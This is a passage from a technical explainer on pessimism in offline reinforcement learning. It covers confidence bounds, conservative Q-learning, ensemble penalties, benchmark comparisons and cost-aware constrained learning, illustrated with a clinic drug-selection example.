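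They then trained neural networks on 500,000 recorded moves from each of four MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games. They knew of no informative uncertainty measure for neural networks, so they penalised distance from the behaviour policy. The pessimistic learner copied near-optimal play and did somewhat better than the play recorded in more exploratory data. In the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, while plug-in learning came close to optimal play when the data contained an intermediate amount of randomness. Their theory suggests that this happens because a penalty on distance treats every unfamiliar action as equally doubtful and does not fade as data accumulate. Conservative Q-learning and ensemble penalties also build pessimism into neural networks.

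Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number, *C\**. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. The standard drug accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 records, so *C\** is 1.1. The earlier theories that assumed full coverage needed a limit on this ratio for every policy, including one that prescribes a newer drug, for which the ratio is 550.

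The plug-in rule can do badly even when *C\** is low. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any dataset size of at least 500 records, there are problems with *C\** at most 1.1 in which the plug-in rule loses nearly 0.3 on average. The pessimistic rule's expected loss is at most of the order of √(C\*/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where *N* is the total number of records. A similar bound holds when the pessimistic rule is compared with any other option that the data cover. If the best drug is missing from the files, the rule can still do nearly as well as a decent drug with plenty of records.

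But always picking the most common drug, without looking at outcomes, would also have solved the 51-drug problem. When the best drug accounts for more than half the records, this rule's expected loss shrinks exponentially with *N*. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the margin makes lower bounds optimal both in such cases and when coverage is thinner. This drawback arises only when there is one type of patient. With two or more types, lower bounds achieve nearly the best possible rate for every *C\**, and the clinic doesn't need to know *C\** in advance.

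### How large the margin has to be

Hoeffding's formula gives wide margins. In the example, the rule would choose the standard drug even if it had failed all 1,000 patients, because its bound of −0.06 would still be above the newer drug's −0.38. An exact calculation gives the newer drug, with its two successes, a lower bound of about 3%, since a drug with a lower success rate would produce that record less than 0.1% of the time. With exact bounds, the rule would choose the newer drug over a standard drug that never worked, but would still strongly favor a standard drug that works for 60% of patients.

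*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) tightens the penalty for sequences of decisions. Its main term is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the value that follows an action, whereas the simpler penalty assumes the widest possible range. When outcomes are certain, this term vanishes, and the loss is inversely proportional to the number of records rather than to its square root.

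Penalties also add up over a sequence, and subtracting a full margin in every state amounts to assuming that all the estimates are at their worst at once. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this as excessive and apply pessimism only to the starting state. For each policy, they collect all the Q-functions from a chosen class that approximately satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded data. The policy's pessimistic value is the lowest starting value among these functions, and the learner picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Because the Bellman equation relates a function's values in different states, they can't all be lowered independently.

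The learned policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover. But the function class must contain a good approximation to every policy's Q-function and be roughly closed under the Bellman update. The exact method is also too slow to run, so Xie and colleagues offer a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

Considering the errors together doesn't always give a tighter bound. Li and colleagues show that, in one-step linear problems, Xie and colleagues' method amounts to limiting the sum of squared errors over all the features. This limit has to be large enough to cover the total error, and in the worst-case model all of that error can fall on one feature. With 51 drugs, Li and colleagues' formulas give a margin for a single drug that is about seven times as wide under this shared limit as when each error has its own limit. Separate limits, which generalise the rule for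 the 51 drugs, have the better guarantee in this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for the least pessimistic estimate of a policy's value that keeps the probability of disappointment acceptably low. They study long-run average reward, with finitely many states and actions and a single continuous record. Their estimate is the worst average reward over all transition probabilities within a set distance of the observed frequencies, measured by a form of relative entropy. The probability of disappointment falls exponentially as the record gets longer, at a rate set by that distance. In the limit of long records, no estimate whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast is less conservative. The result extends to the estimated value of the best policy, where the optimizer's curse arises. Finding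 the worst case is NP-hard in general, and their approximation can take time exponential in the number of states and actions.

### The case for greedy and optimistic rules

Jin and colleagues also prove that, in linear problems, their method is minimax optimal up to factors of *d* and *H*, which means that no method could have a much better worst case. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that worst-case optimality is a weak argument for pessimism. They study one-step problems and rules that pick the action with the highest value of

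observed mean + α / √n

A negative α gives lower confidence bounds, α = 0 gives the plug-in (or greedy) rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with few records. For fixed numbers of records per action, every rule in this family is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, provided that |α| is no larger than an ordinary confidence margin requires.

To see why, suppose the standard drug works for 40% of patients and the fifty newer ones for 60%. Lower bounds still choose the standard drug, so the success rate is 20 percentage points lower than it could be. The plug-in and optimistic rules almost certainly choose a newer drug with a perfect record and lose nothing. The worst case is taken over both this problem and the original one. Every rule has a worst-case loss of at least the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of records for the action with the fewest,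 because that action might be the best.

A stricter standard would require a rule to stay, on every problem, within a constant factor of the best minimax-optimal rule for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule meets this standard. For example, a rule for choosing between two drugs might pick the first unless the second looks better by some threshold. It makes fewer mistakes than a rule that picks whichever drug looks better when the first drug is in fact better, and more when the second is. As data accumulate, the ratio between the two rules' error rates grows without limit, so no rule can meet the standard in both cases.

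Yin and Wang nevertheless derive a lower limit on the loss for each individual problem, and their pessimistic method nearly reaches it. The two results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues compare a rule with one that may happen to suit the problem at hand, while Yin and Wang's limit accounts for the possibility that the true problem is slightly different, in a way the data can hardly reveal.

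Xiao and colleagues give two reasons to prefer pessimism all the same. The first is that it suits more patterns of coverage. Lower bounds do well if at least one good action has many records, while the optimistic rule needs many records of all the actions worse than some good one. If one of 51 drugs, picked at random, has plentiful data, lower bounds have a better guarantee than optimism with probability at least 98%. This result is about guarantees, not actual losses, but in their simulations the share of problems on which lower bounds were the best of the three rules also approached 100% as the number of actions grew. Real coverage is not random. The case for pessimism is stronger if physicians favoured drugs that work, and weaker if the records predate a better treatment.

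The other reason is that the rules do differ on a criterion that divides a rule's loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when we know which action is best. In the original example, 1,000 records of the best drug give a typical error of about 0.01, and the plug-in rule's loss of 0.20 is about 16 times that error. With a million records, the ratio would be about 500. In the reversed example, the best drug has two records and a typical error of 0.29, so the pessimistic rule's loss of 0.20 is smaller than the error. Xiao and colleagues prove that lower bounds keep this ratio within a logarithmic factor on every problem, and that the greedy and optimistic rules do not.

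Lower bounds do best under this criterion because it allows larger losses when the best action has few records, which is where pessimism does badly. The criterion is reasonable for a clinic that expects to have many records of good treatments. But pessimism is not necessary for choosing well. A clinic with good evidence that newer drugs tend to be better would do better to put that evidence into a prior and shrink its estimates toward it. Pessimism is easier to justify when the clinic has to promise a minimum success rate, because the lower-bound rule picks the drug with the highest rate the clinic can guarantee, even if another drug is better.

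## Conservative Q-learning and ensemble penalties

The margin for each of the 51 drugs depended on how many records the clinic had of that drug. There is no such count for a neural network that estimates Q-values from whole patient files, because almost every file is unique, and nobody has a practical formula for a reliable confidence bound on the network's output. Conservative Q-learning and ensemble methods don't need such a bound. Conservative Q-learning trains the network to give low estimates for unfamiliar actions. Ensemble methods train several networks and lower an estimate more where the networks disagree more.

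### The conservative Q-learning loss

A Q-network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In plain offline Q-learning, the loss is the average squared difference between the network's estimates and their Bellman updates, known as the Bellman error. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms, both averaged over the recorded states:

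loss = α × (average Q-value of the actions the learner favours − average Q-value of the recorded actions) + ½ × (Bellman error)

The first term lowers the estimates of actions that the current policy favours, because an inflated estimate does harm by leading the policy to choose that action. The second has a minus sign, so reducing the loss raises the estimates of recorded actions. If the policy picks an action exactly as often as the physicians did, the two effects cancel. The Bellman error keeps the estimates tied to the recorded results, and the weight α controls how far the other two terms can move them from those results.

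### Three drugs

This example covers 100 recorded visits by one type of patient and ignores whatever happens after each visit. Physicians prescribed drug A at 80 of these visits and drugs B and C at 10 each. A worked 48 times, B 5 times and C 8 times. C's observed success rate of 80% is higher than its true rate of 50% by chance. A clinic wants to evaluate a policy that gives A to 40% of these patients, B to 10% and C to 50%.

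If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each drug, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(drug) = observed rate − α × (share under the new policy / share in the files − 1)

With α = 0.1, C's estimate falls by 0.4, because the new policy would use C five times as often as the physicians did. A's estimate rises by 0.05. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler loss that only lowers estimates, and its formula omits the "− 1".

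| | A | B | C | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Observed rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Estimate, pushing down only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Estimate, pushing down and up | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The version that only pushes estimates down puts every drug's estimate below its true rate. The full loss overestimates A, but its estimate for the policy as a whole is still below the true value, and much closer to it than the first version's. Both versions rank A above C, whereas the raw rates rank C above A.

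The penalty depends on the drugs' shares of the files, not on the number of visits. With 100,000 visits in the same proportions, C's observed rate would be very close to 0.50, but the same α would still subtract 0.4. The clinic would have to lower α as its files grew to avoid this.

The downward push also has to change as the policy changes. If the clinic responded to these estimates by giving everyone drug A, the loss would no longer push C's estimate down, only up, to 0.90, and C would look best again. The usual version of conservative Q-learning therefore pushes down each action's Q-value in proportion to the exponential of its current value, so the push on an estimate grows as the estimate rises.

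### What the theorems cover

Kumar and colleagues prove a separate result for each loss. If the loss only pushes Q-values down and α is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned Q-value of every action in every recorded state is at most its true value. With the full loss, the guarantee applies only to the policy's expected Q-value in each recorded state, as in the table. It requires the loss to push Q-values down for actions drawn from exactly the policy under evaluation, and up for actions drawn from exactly the recorded behaviour.

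Both results assume a table of separate estimates, and that the physicians used each action in question at least sometimes. Kumar and colleagues extend the second result to linear models and to a class of very wide neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work. A third theorem covers learning, where the policy changes between updates, and gives a lower bound on the policy's value if the policy changes slowly enough. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate below the Q-network's.

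It is hard to know in practice whether α is large enough. In the example, the policy's estimate is 0.69 − 1.8α, so α must be at least 0.083 to bring it down to the true 0.54. The clinic can't compute this figure without knowing the true success rates. The theorem gives a general threshold, but it includes constants that are seldom known in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the usual fixed setting between 1 and 10. The alternative is to adjust α during training according to the gap in Q-values between unfamiliar and recorded actions.

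Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained networks' estimates were too high. They used three datasets for a one-legged hopping robot from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for mostly simulated tasks. For each dataset, they subtracted the return the learned policy earned from the average value the network predicted. The differences were −43, −11 and −7 for the full loss and −151, −23 and −157 for the version that only pushes values down. They also tried taking the lowest estimate from 20 networks, which was too high by about 24,000, 2,500 and 885,000. Conservative Q-learning therefore underestimated on these tasks, but averages over three datasets are weak evidence of how often it would overestimate elsewhere.

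### The minimum of several estimates

Taking the lowest of several estimates is nevertheless a form of pessimism, and it resembles the lower confidence bounds of the previous section. Suppose that N networks give estimates of the form m + σz, where m is their common mean, σ is their standard deviation, and each network has its own independent standard normal z. The lowest estimate is then m + σ × (the lowest z). By symmetry, the lowest of N such draws is on average as far below zero as the highest is above it. The average of the highest draw is the expected disappointment in Smith and Winkler's example of equally good options. Therefore

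average of the lowest estimate = m − c × σ

where c is 0.56 for N = 2, 1.54 for N = 10 and 3.04 for N = 500. The effect that makes the highest estimate too optimistic here supplies the margin.

The multiple grows slowly with the number of networks, and going from 10 networks to 500 only doubles the margin. The lowest of N estimates typically lies near the value that a single estimate has about a 1 in N chance of falling below. Because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly, that value changes little as N increases.

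An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, used this relation to explain a surprising result. Their method, SAC-N, takes soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that already uses the lower of two estimates, and raises the number of Q-networks from 2 to N. Every network learns to predict the same target, which is the reward plus the discounted minimum of the N estimates for the next state (along with a bonus for varied behaviour). The policy learns to maximise the lowest of the N estimates.

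The penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions because training forces the networks' estimates to agree for recorded ones. In a run with ten networks, An and colleagues found a much larger gap between the mean and minimum estimates for random actions than for recorded ones. Unlike conservative Q-learning, SAC-N can leave an unrecorded action unpenalized if all the networks extrapolate to similar values for it. An and colleagues see this as an advantage because some unrecorded actions are good. Their policies chose actions further from the data than policies trained with conservative Q-learning did.

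### Why diversity reduces the number of networks

SAC-N sometimes needs a very large ensemble. An and colleagues used 10 or 20 networks for two simulated robots, halfcheetah and walker2d, except on one dataset that needed 100. They used 200 to 500 for the hopping robot. Kumar and colleagues had tested their ensembles of up to 20 networks only on the hopping robot, which probably explains part of the huge overestimates they found.

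An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to the similarity of their slopes. Suppose the recorded doses are near 10 mg and ten networks agree on the value there. Each network's estimate for 15 mg depends on the slope it uses to extrapolate, which the data barely constrain. If the slopes average 0.02 per mg, the mean estimate for 15 mg is 0.10 higher than for 10 mg. If all ten slopes are the same, the minimum is also 0.10 higher, and the policy moves to the untested dose without any penalty. If the slopes instead have a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimates for 15 mg have a standard deviation of 0.10. Their minimum is then on average 1.54 × 0.10 below their mean, which puts it about 0.05 below the estimate for 10 mg.

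When the policy adjusts several drugs at once, the slopes need to agree in only one direction to leave a gap in the penalty. An and colleagues prove that when the slopes are closely aligned, there is always a direction in which the estimates barely differ between networks. Adding networks raises the multiple c, but the penalty stays small where the standard deviation is tiny.

Their second method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a loss term that penalises similarity between the networks' slopes at recorded actions. It needed 10 networks for halfcheetah and walker2d, and 50 for hopper. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the need for large ensembles as SAC-N's drawback and diversity as the remedy.

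Not all ensemble diversity helps. An and colleagues also tried rewarding differences between the networks' Q-values themselves. On one dataset of expert play, the resulting policies earned a return of at most 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The networks' estimates varied almost as much for recorded actions as for random ones, and a penalty that is nearly the same for every action does little to steer the policy toward familiar ones.

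### Ensembles of world models

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, use ensembles to predict what happens next rather than to estimate Q-values. Each method trains several models of the transition probabilities, generates artificial visits from them, and trains a policy on those visits. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each artificial visit, in proportion to the models' uncertainty. MOReL ends the artificial course of treatment with a large penalty as soon as the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold.

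As in pessimistic value iteration, the penalised value is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the penalty covers the true error. That error is unknown, so the algorithms base the penalty on estimated uncertainty, and the guarantee no longer applies. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues say that estimating uncertainty with deep networks is difficult and unreliable, so they instead use conservative Q-learning to lower the estimated values of state-action pairs generated by a learned model.

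### How shared targets can turn pessimism into optimism

An ensemble method can include pessimism in the training targets, as SAC-N does, or apply it only after training. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that including it in the targets can backfire. Both procedures they compare end by subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. With shared targets, the learner also makes this subtraction at every update and trains all the networks on the result. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate for the next state.

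Fitting a straight line shows what can go wrong. If a learner has values for doses of 1 and 2 units and extrapolates to 3 units, its estimate is

Q(3) = 2 × Q(2) − Q(1)

Because of the minus sign, lowering the value at 1 unit raises the estimate at 3 units. If the shared targets subtract 0.3 at 1 unit and 0.1 at 2 units, the estimate at 3 units rises by 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. The "lower bound" for 3 units then ends up above the estimate the networks would have given without pessimism, unless they disagree about that dose by more than 0.1.

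With independent targets, each network fits a line through its own two values. If these values vary independently with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimates for 3 units have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. Subtracting this standard deviation cannot raise the estimate, because a standard deviation is never negative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks. In both procedures, uncertainty passes from state to state with weights that can be negative. Independent targets use the standard deviation of the weighted sum of errors, while shared targets use the weighted sum of the standard deviations, which can be negative. They also simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models and discarded those in which the updates would diverge. In 221 of the runs, shared targets gave at least one state-action pair a bonus instead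 of a penalty.

Their own method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), uses independent targets. They tested it on D4RL's ant mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal by combining pieces of recorded paths, none of which aimed at that goal. In one of the two large mazes, MSG with 64 networks scored 72.6, compared with the 15.8 that Kumar and colleagues reported for conservative Q-learning. Versions with shared targets failed altogether on these mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

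On the easier walking tasks, a shared minimum over four networks worked as well as MSG, but with 64 networks it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. But An and colleagues got their high scores with a shared minimum over hundreds of networks, so the flaw doesn't always appear. The theorem proves that the reversal can happen when the learner uses the mean minus the standard deviation, but not how often it happens or whether the minimum is equally affected.

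Independent training has limits too. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles alone could be inadequate for robots whose movements are chaotic, and when the data contained only expert behaviour, since the networks had not been trained on bad actions. The researchers then added a term like the one in conservative Q-learning. Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters need less compute, but they were unreliable on the mazes.

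### Scores on D4RL and later comparisons

D4RL scores a random policy at 0 and an expert trained online at 100. Conservative Q-learning made its name on mixed data. When the recorded data for the hopping robot came partly from random and partly from expert behaviour, it scored 110.5, and the best of the five rival methods scored 11.1. On data from a single policy it roughly matched the best rivals. An and colleagues later ran a wider comparison on 18 datasets for three walking or hopping robots:

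| Method | Average of 18 datasets | Hopping robot, mediocre data | Halfcheetah, random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the data | 49.9 | 54.1 | 2.2 |
| SAC, two networks | 16.2 | 0.8 | 29.7 |
| MOReL | 65.1 | 84.0 | 38.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 73.7 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 | 28.0 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 | 28.4 |

SAC with two networks, which has very little pessimism, performed very poorly on most datasets, so some penalty helps. It did slightly better than SAC-N and EDAC on the random halfcheetah data. Random behaviour covers many actions, so a strong penalty is less necessary there.

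These scores depend heavily on tuning. An and colleagues chose the number of networks and the weight of the diversity term separately for different datasets. On the mediocre hopping data, EDAC with 50 networks scored 7.3 without the diversity term, 101.6 with a weight of 1, and 75.5 with a weight of 5. On another hopping dataset, raising the weight from 1 to 5 cut the score from 101.0 to 20.6.

Researchers usually choose such settings by running the trained policies and keeping the best, which for the clinic would mean trying them on patients. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that many published scores aren't comparable because researchers rarely report how much of this online testing they did. They train 20 policies per method, with settings drawn from a fixed range, then repeatedly draw 8 of these policies and use a selection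 rule to pick one after a limited number of noisy trials. The score is the true average return of the policy picked, so a lucky trial doesn't inflate it. They conclude from the literature that no method does well on every dataset, and note that most of the methods they considered had been tested only on D4RL's walking robots and a simulated hand.

Newer comparisons also suggest that the older methods can be too pessimistic. On the random halfcheetah data, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 38.8 for its own, less conservative method and 28.4 for EDAC, which had three times as many training steps. The new method's designers made this comparison, and 38.8 is no better than MOReL's score in 2021. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the penalty's size in another ensemble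 method and found that moderate penalties worked best. Adding networks helped at first and then made little difference.

Conservative Q-learning shows the same pattern. An and colleagues gave it more networks, which added a second kind of pessimism, and its score on the mediocre hopping data fell from 61.9 with two networks to 43.7 with a hundred. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour in the data grew. A larger random share can also leave less expert behaviour to learn from, so pessimism may not be the only cause. Cal-QL, a later variant, uses the returns observed in the data to limit how far it lowers its value estimates, which *SMAC* (2026) describes as a correction for underestimation.

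Pessimism may not be the only way to correct inflated estimates. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, mentions evidence that rescaling a network's internal features, or periodically resetting the network, could replace the usual penalties, although neither technique provides any bound.

### A useful penalty and a calibrated bound

A bound is *calibrated* if its error rate matches the stated rate. A penalty can improve the choice of policy without giving a calibrated bound. With α = 0.05 in the three-drug example, conservative Q-learning estimates A at 0.625 and C at 0.60, which corrects the ranking, so the clinic prefers A. But the estimate for the policy under evaluation is 0.60, above its true value of 0.54, so the penalty is too small to give a lower bound.

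The gap between the two is widest in the settings researchers choose for performance. In MSG's best runs on the mazes, the policy maximised the ensemble's mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation measured normally distributed errors correctly, the true value would fall below this bound about 3 times in 100,000 for 4 standard deviations and less than once in a thousand trillion for 8. Steering a simulated robot through a maze doesn't require that much confidence, so it is more likely that the networks' disagreement understates their error, or that a strong penalty helps training for other reasons.

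SAC-N's minimum has no stated error rate either. If the true value were one more draw from the same distribution as the N estimates, it would be the lowest of the N + 1 with probability 1/(N + 1), or 9% for ten networks and 0.2% for 500. But the networks learn from the same records and targets, and differ mainly in their random starting parameters. Their spread therefore reflects how training varies between runs and leaves out any error they all share.

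A calibrated margin must be tested against outcomes. One approach, conformal calibration, sets aside some records, measures the prediction errors on them, and scales the margin until it covers a stated share of those errors. *UNIQ* (2026) applies it to an ensemble penalty and describes this use in reinforcement learning as underexplored. Even then, the records set aside reflect the physicians' choices, and the selected policy may choose differently.

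Shifting every estimate by the same amount leaves the ranking of plans unchanged but can change which ones pass a fixed limit on harm. When researchers apply the same methods to estimates of harm, a high reward score is therefore weak evidence that the selected plan stays within its limit.

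## Raising estimates of harm in constrained learning

A learner that has to respect a risk limit can also be pessimistic about cost, by raising its estimates instead of lowering them. The reversed rule is:

maximise estimated reward, subject to estimated cost + margin ≤ κ

Here κ is the limit, and the margin grows with the uncertainty of the cost estimate. If the estimate plus the margin is an upper confidence bound that holds for all plans at once, then, with the stated probability, every plan that passes is within the limit. Researchers lack such a bound for neural networks, so they have adapted ensembles and conservative Q-learning to estimate cost, with some experiments offline and others online.

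### How training comes to underestimate cost

Many constrained learners combine reward and cost in one objective:

estimated reward − λ × (estimated cost − κ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of harm. The learner alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the estimated harm is above the limit and lowers it, as far as zero, when the estimated harm is below.

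While λ is positive, the policy moves towards actions with low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only by chance. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors that average zero across all actions do not average zero across the actions chosen this way. This is the optimizer's curse applied to choosing the lowest estimate. If ten treatments are equally harmful and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 hospital days, the lowest estimate is about 0.15 days too low on average.

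The Bellman update passes this error back to earlier visits, because the low estimate for one visit becomes part of the target for the visit before it. At that earlier visit, the policy again picks the lowest of ten noisy estimates. If the same error occurs at every visit and the discount factor is 0.9, the errors add up to about 1.5 days, ten times the error from a single visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total would be a hundred times the single error.

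Adjusting λ makes the problem worse. Training pushes the policy toward plans with low estimated harm mainly after estimated harm exceeds the limit. Once the estimates are low enough, λ falls and training shifts back toward reward, even if the true harm hasn't changed. If the limit is 5 days and a plan's true harm is 5.5 days, an estimate of 4.8 leads the learner to lower λ when it should raise it.

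Two groups have measured this bias in online experiments by running the current policy and comparing its actual costs with the estimates. Wu and colleagues averaged 100 runs at a time for soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, and found that it severely underestimated cost and often violated its constraints on two example tasks. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) averaged 1,000 runs for two other well-known methods, one without a multiplier, and found that both consistently underestimated cost. Underestimates may last longer offline, where no new results correct them.

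A simple remedy is to train two cost networks and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the underestimation of cost but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to the similarity of the two networks, whose errors tend to occur in the same places.

### Ensembles of cost estimates

Wu and colleagues use a larger ensemble in their method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), and replace the cost estimate in the objective with

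upper estimate = mean of the networks + k × their standard deviation

CAL uses four networks for tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit, and six for navigation tasks in which a robot presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. The networks learn from the same data and differ only in their starting parameters. Each network uses its own estimate for the next state as a target, so CAL avoids the shared targets that Ghasemipour and colleagues found could turn a penalty into a bonus.

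Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 on every benchmark task except one, where they used 0.8. With k = 0.5, the true cost would exceed the upper estimate 31% of the time if the errors were normally distributed and the networks' disagreement measured their spread correctly. On one of the button tasks, the upper estimate was not above the true cost early in training. They attribute this to costs being so rare that the networks had little to learn from.

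The choice of k still matters in practice. Larger values generally gave lower costs, but very large ones limited reward. With k = 0, violations were much more frequent, and on two of the button tasks the learner never settled on a policy within the limit. The number of networks made less difference, although a larger ensemble helped on a harder task.

CAL's formula is more cautious than k suggests because it computes the margin separately for each state and action, and then averages the upper estimates over states. Suppose the estimates for 100 equally common states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 day. The error of their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 days, so with k = 2 a margin of 0.2 days would be enough, but averaging the separate margins gives 2 days. Real networks make similar errors in similar states, so the excess is smaller in practice, but the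 margin for a whole plan still tends to be too wide relative to the margin for a single state.

CAL also benefits from collecting data as it learns. Its second component adds a quadratic penalty that steadies the policy when its estimated cost is near the limit. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same states, and the new data bring the networks' estimates closer together. This shrinks the margin, so the policy can earn more reward. A fixed dataset provides no new data to shrink the margin. Wu and colleagues leave a fully offline version to future work.

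The test closest to the offline setting was on an advertising platform that bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The platform could update its bidding policy only once a week, using past records, and was supposed to maximise the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL still violated 17.3% of these constraints, but four other methods violated between 19.5% and 23.1%, and CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the best of them.

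*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula offline, with four networks and k = 2. Its method, DRCORL, first trains a generative model to imitate the recorded behaviour and then keeps the new policy close to it. DRCORL trains the policy to increase reward when the upper estimate is well below the limit, to reduce cost when it is well above, and to do both when it is near the limit.

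### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

Reversing the two terms that conservative Q-learning adds to its loss raises the estimated cost of an action that the new policy would use more often than the physicians did. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each drug and ignores later visits, the result is

estimated cost = observed rate + α × (share under the new policy / share in the files − 1)

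In the three-drug example from the previous section, A was given at 80 of 100 recorded visits and B and C at 10 each. The cost is 1 when a patient has a serious reaction. The true reaction rates are 2.5% for A and 10% for both B and C. The files show 2 reactions to A, 1 to B and none to C. A drug with a 10% rate would cause no reactions in 10 visits 35% of the time. The clinic's limit is 3%, and α is 1 percentage point.

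| Plan | True harm | Observed harm | Pushing up only | Pushing up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for 40%, B for 10%, C for 50% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| A for everyone | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| The physicians' practice | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The clinic would approve the first plan if it used only the observed rates, even though the plan's true rate of harm is more than twice the limit. Both pessimistic versions reject it. The version that drops the "− 1" from the formula, and so only raises estimates, also rejects the second plan, the only one of the three whose true rate is within the limit. The full version correctly approves the second plan.

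The full version's estimate for the first plan is still well below the true 7%, so it is not an upper bound. The full version also accepts the physicians' own practice, whose true harm is over the limit. It adds no margin for a plan that copies the record, even though a rate of a few percent is quite uncertain when estimated from 100 visits.

In addition to using their ensemble, Guo and colleagues adjust harm estimates only upward. CPQ, an earlier offline method (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2022), also builds on conservative Q-learning. As Guo and colleagues describe it, CPQ gives high harm estimates to unfamiliar actions as well as unsafe ones, and updates its reward estimates using only actions it classifies as safe. This treats missing evidence as evidence of harm. It prevents the clinic from approving drug C on the basis of a short clean record, but it would block approval just as strongly if C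 were the safest of the three drugs.

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to be more selective with their offline method, FASP. They score each recorded action by the largest cost that followed within a set number of steps, discounted by 5% for each step of delay. An action 5 steps before a collision with a cost of 1 scores 0.77. They label every action with a score above 0.5 as unsafe, which gives the learner about 14 steps of warning before such a collision.

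A generative network then produces more state-action pairs, and a classifier trained on the labels picks out the unsafe ones. To find unfamiliar pairs, Tao and colleagues set the generator's inputs slightly outside the recorded range and keep the outputs that the network reconstructs badly. During training, they require the average estimated harm of all these unsafe and unfamiliar pairs to be at least the limit, and their average estimated reward to be below a second threshold.

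Tao and colleagues prove that a large enough weight on the first requirement raises the cost estimates to the limit. As in conservative Q-learning, the size of the increase depends on a ratio, here a pair's share of the generated pairs divided by its share of the recorded data. The proof therefore doesn't cover pairs missing from the record, because the ratio's denominator would be zero. Since the estimates only have to reach the limit, an estimate just above it indicates that the learner should avoid the action, but not how harmful the action is.

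COptiDICE (Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead learns how often the best policy within the limit would visit each state and action, and then extracts a policy from those frequencies.

### Extra cost near known dangers

The online method of Gao and colleagues, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the learner has incurred a cost. It adds a surcharge to the cost of any state that resembles them:

surcharge = √( sum over the ten nearest remembered states of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) )

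Before rescaling, the amount added to the harm estimate is 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, 0.33 if they are at 0.3, and 0.10 if they are at 1. The sum is an approximate count of earlier visits to the danger zone.

In pessimism, the margin usually shrinks as data accumulate, as it did for the clinic's 51 drugs, but this surcharge grows with the number of bad experiences nearby. It corrects underestimates of harm where the learner's data already suggest danger. A new drug with no records and no resemblance to any known danger would get almost no surcharge, even though the clinic knows least about it.

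MICE also adjusts the weight of the surcharge during training, raising it when the estimates are below the measured costs and lowering it when they are above. The weight shrinks over training, so the surcharge eventually disappears. The learner must run its current policy to measure costs, so this correction is unavailable offline. Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory could come from recorded data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too dangerous.

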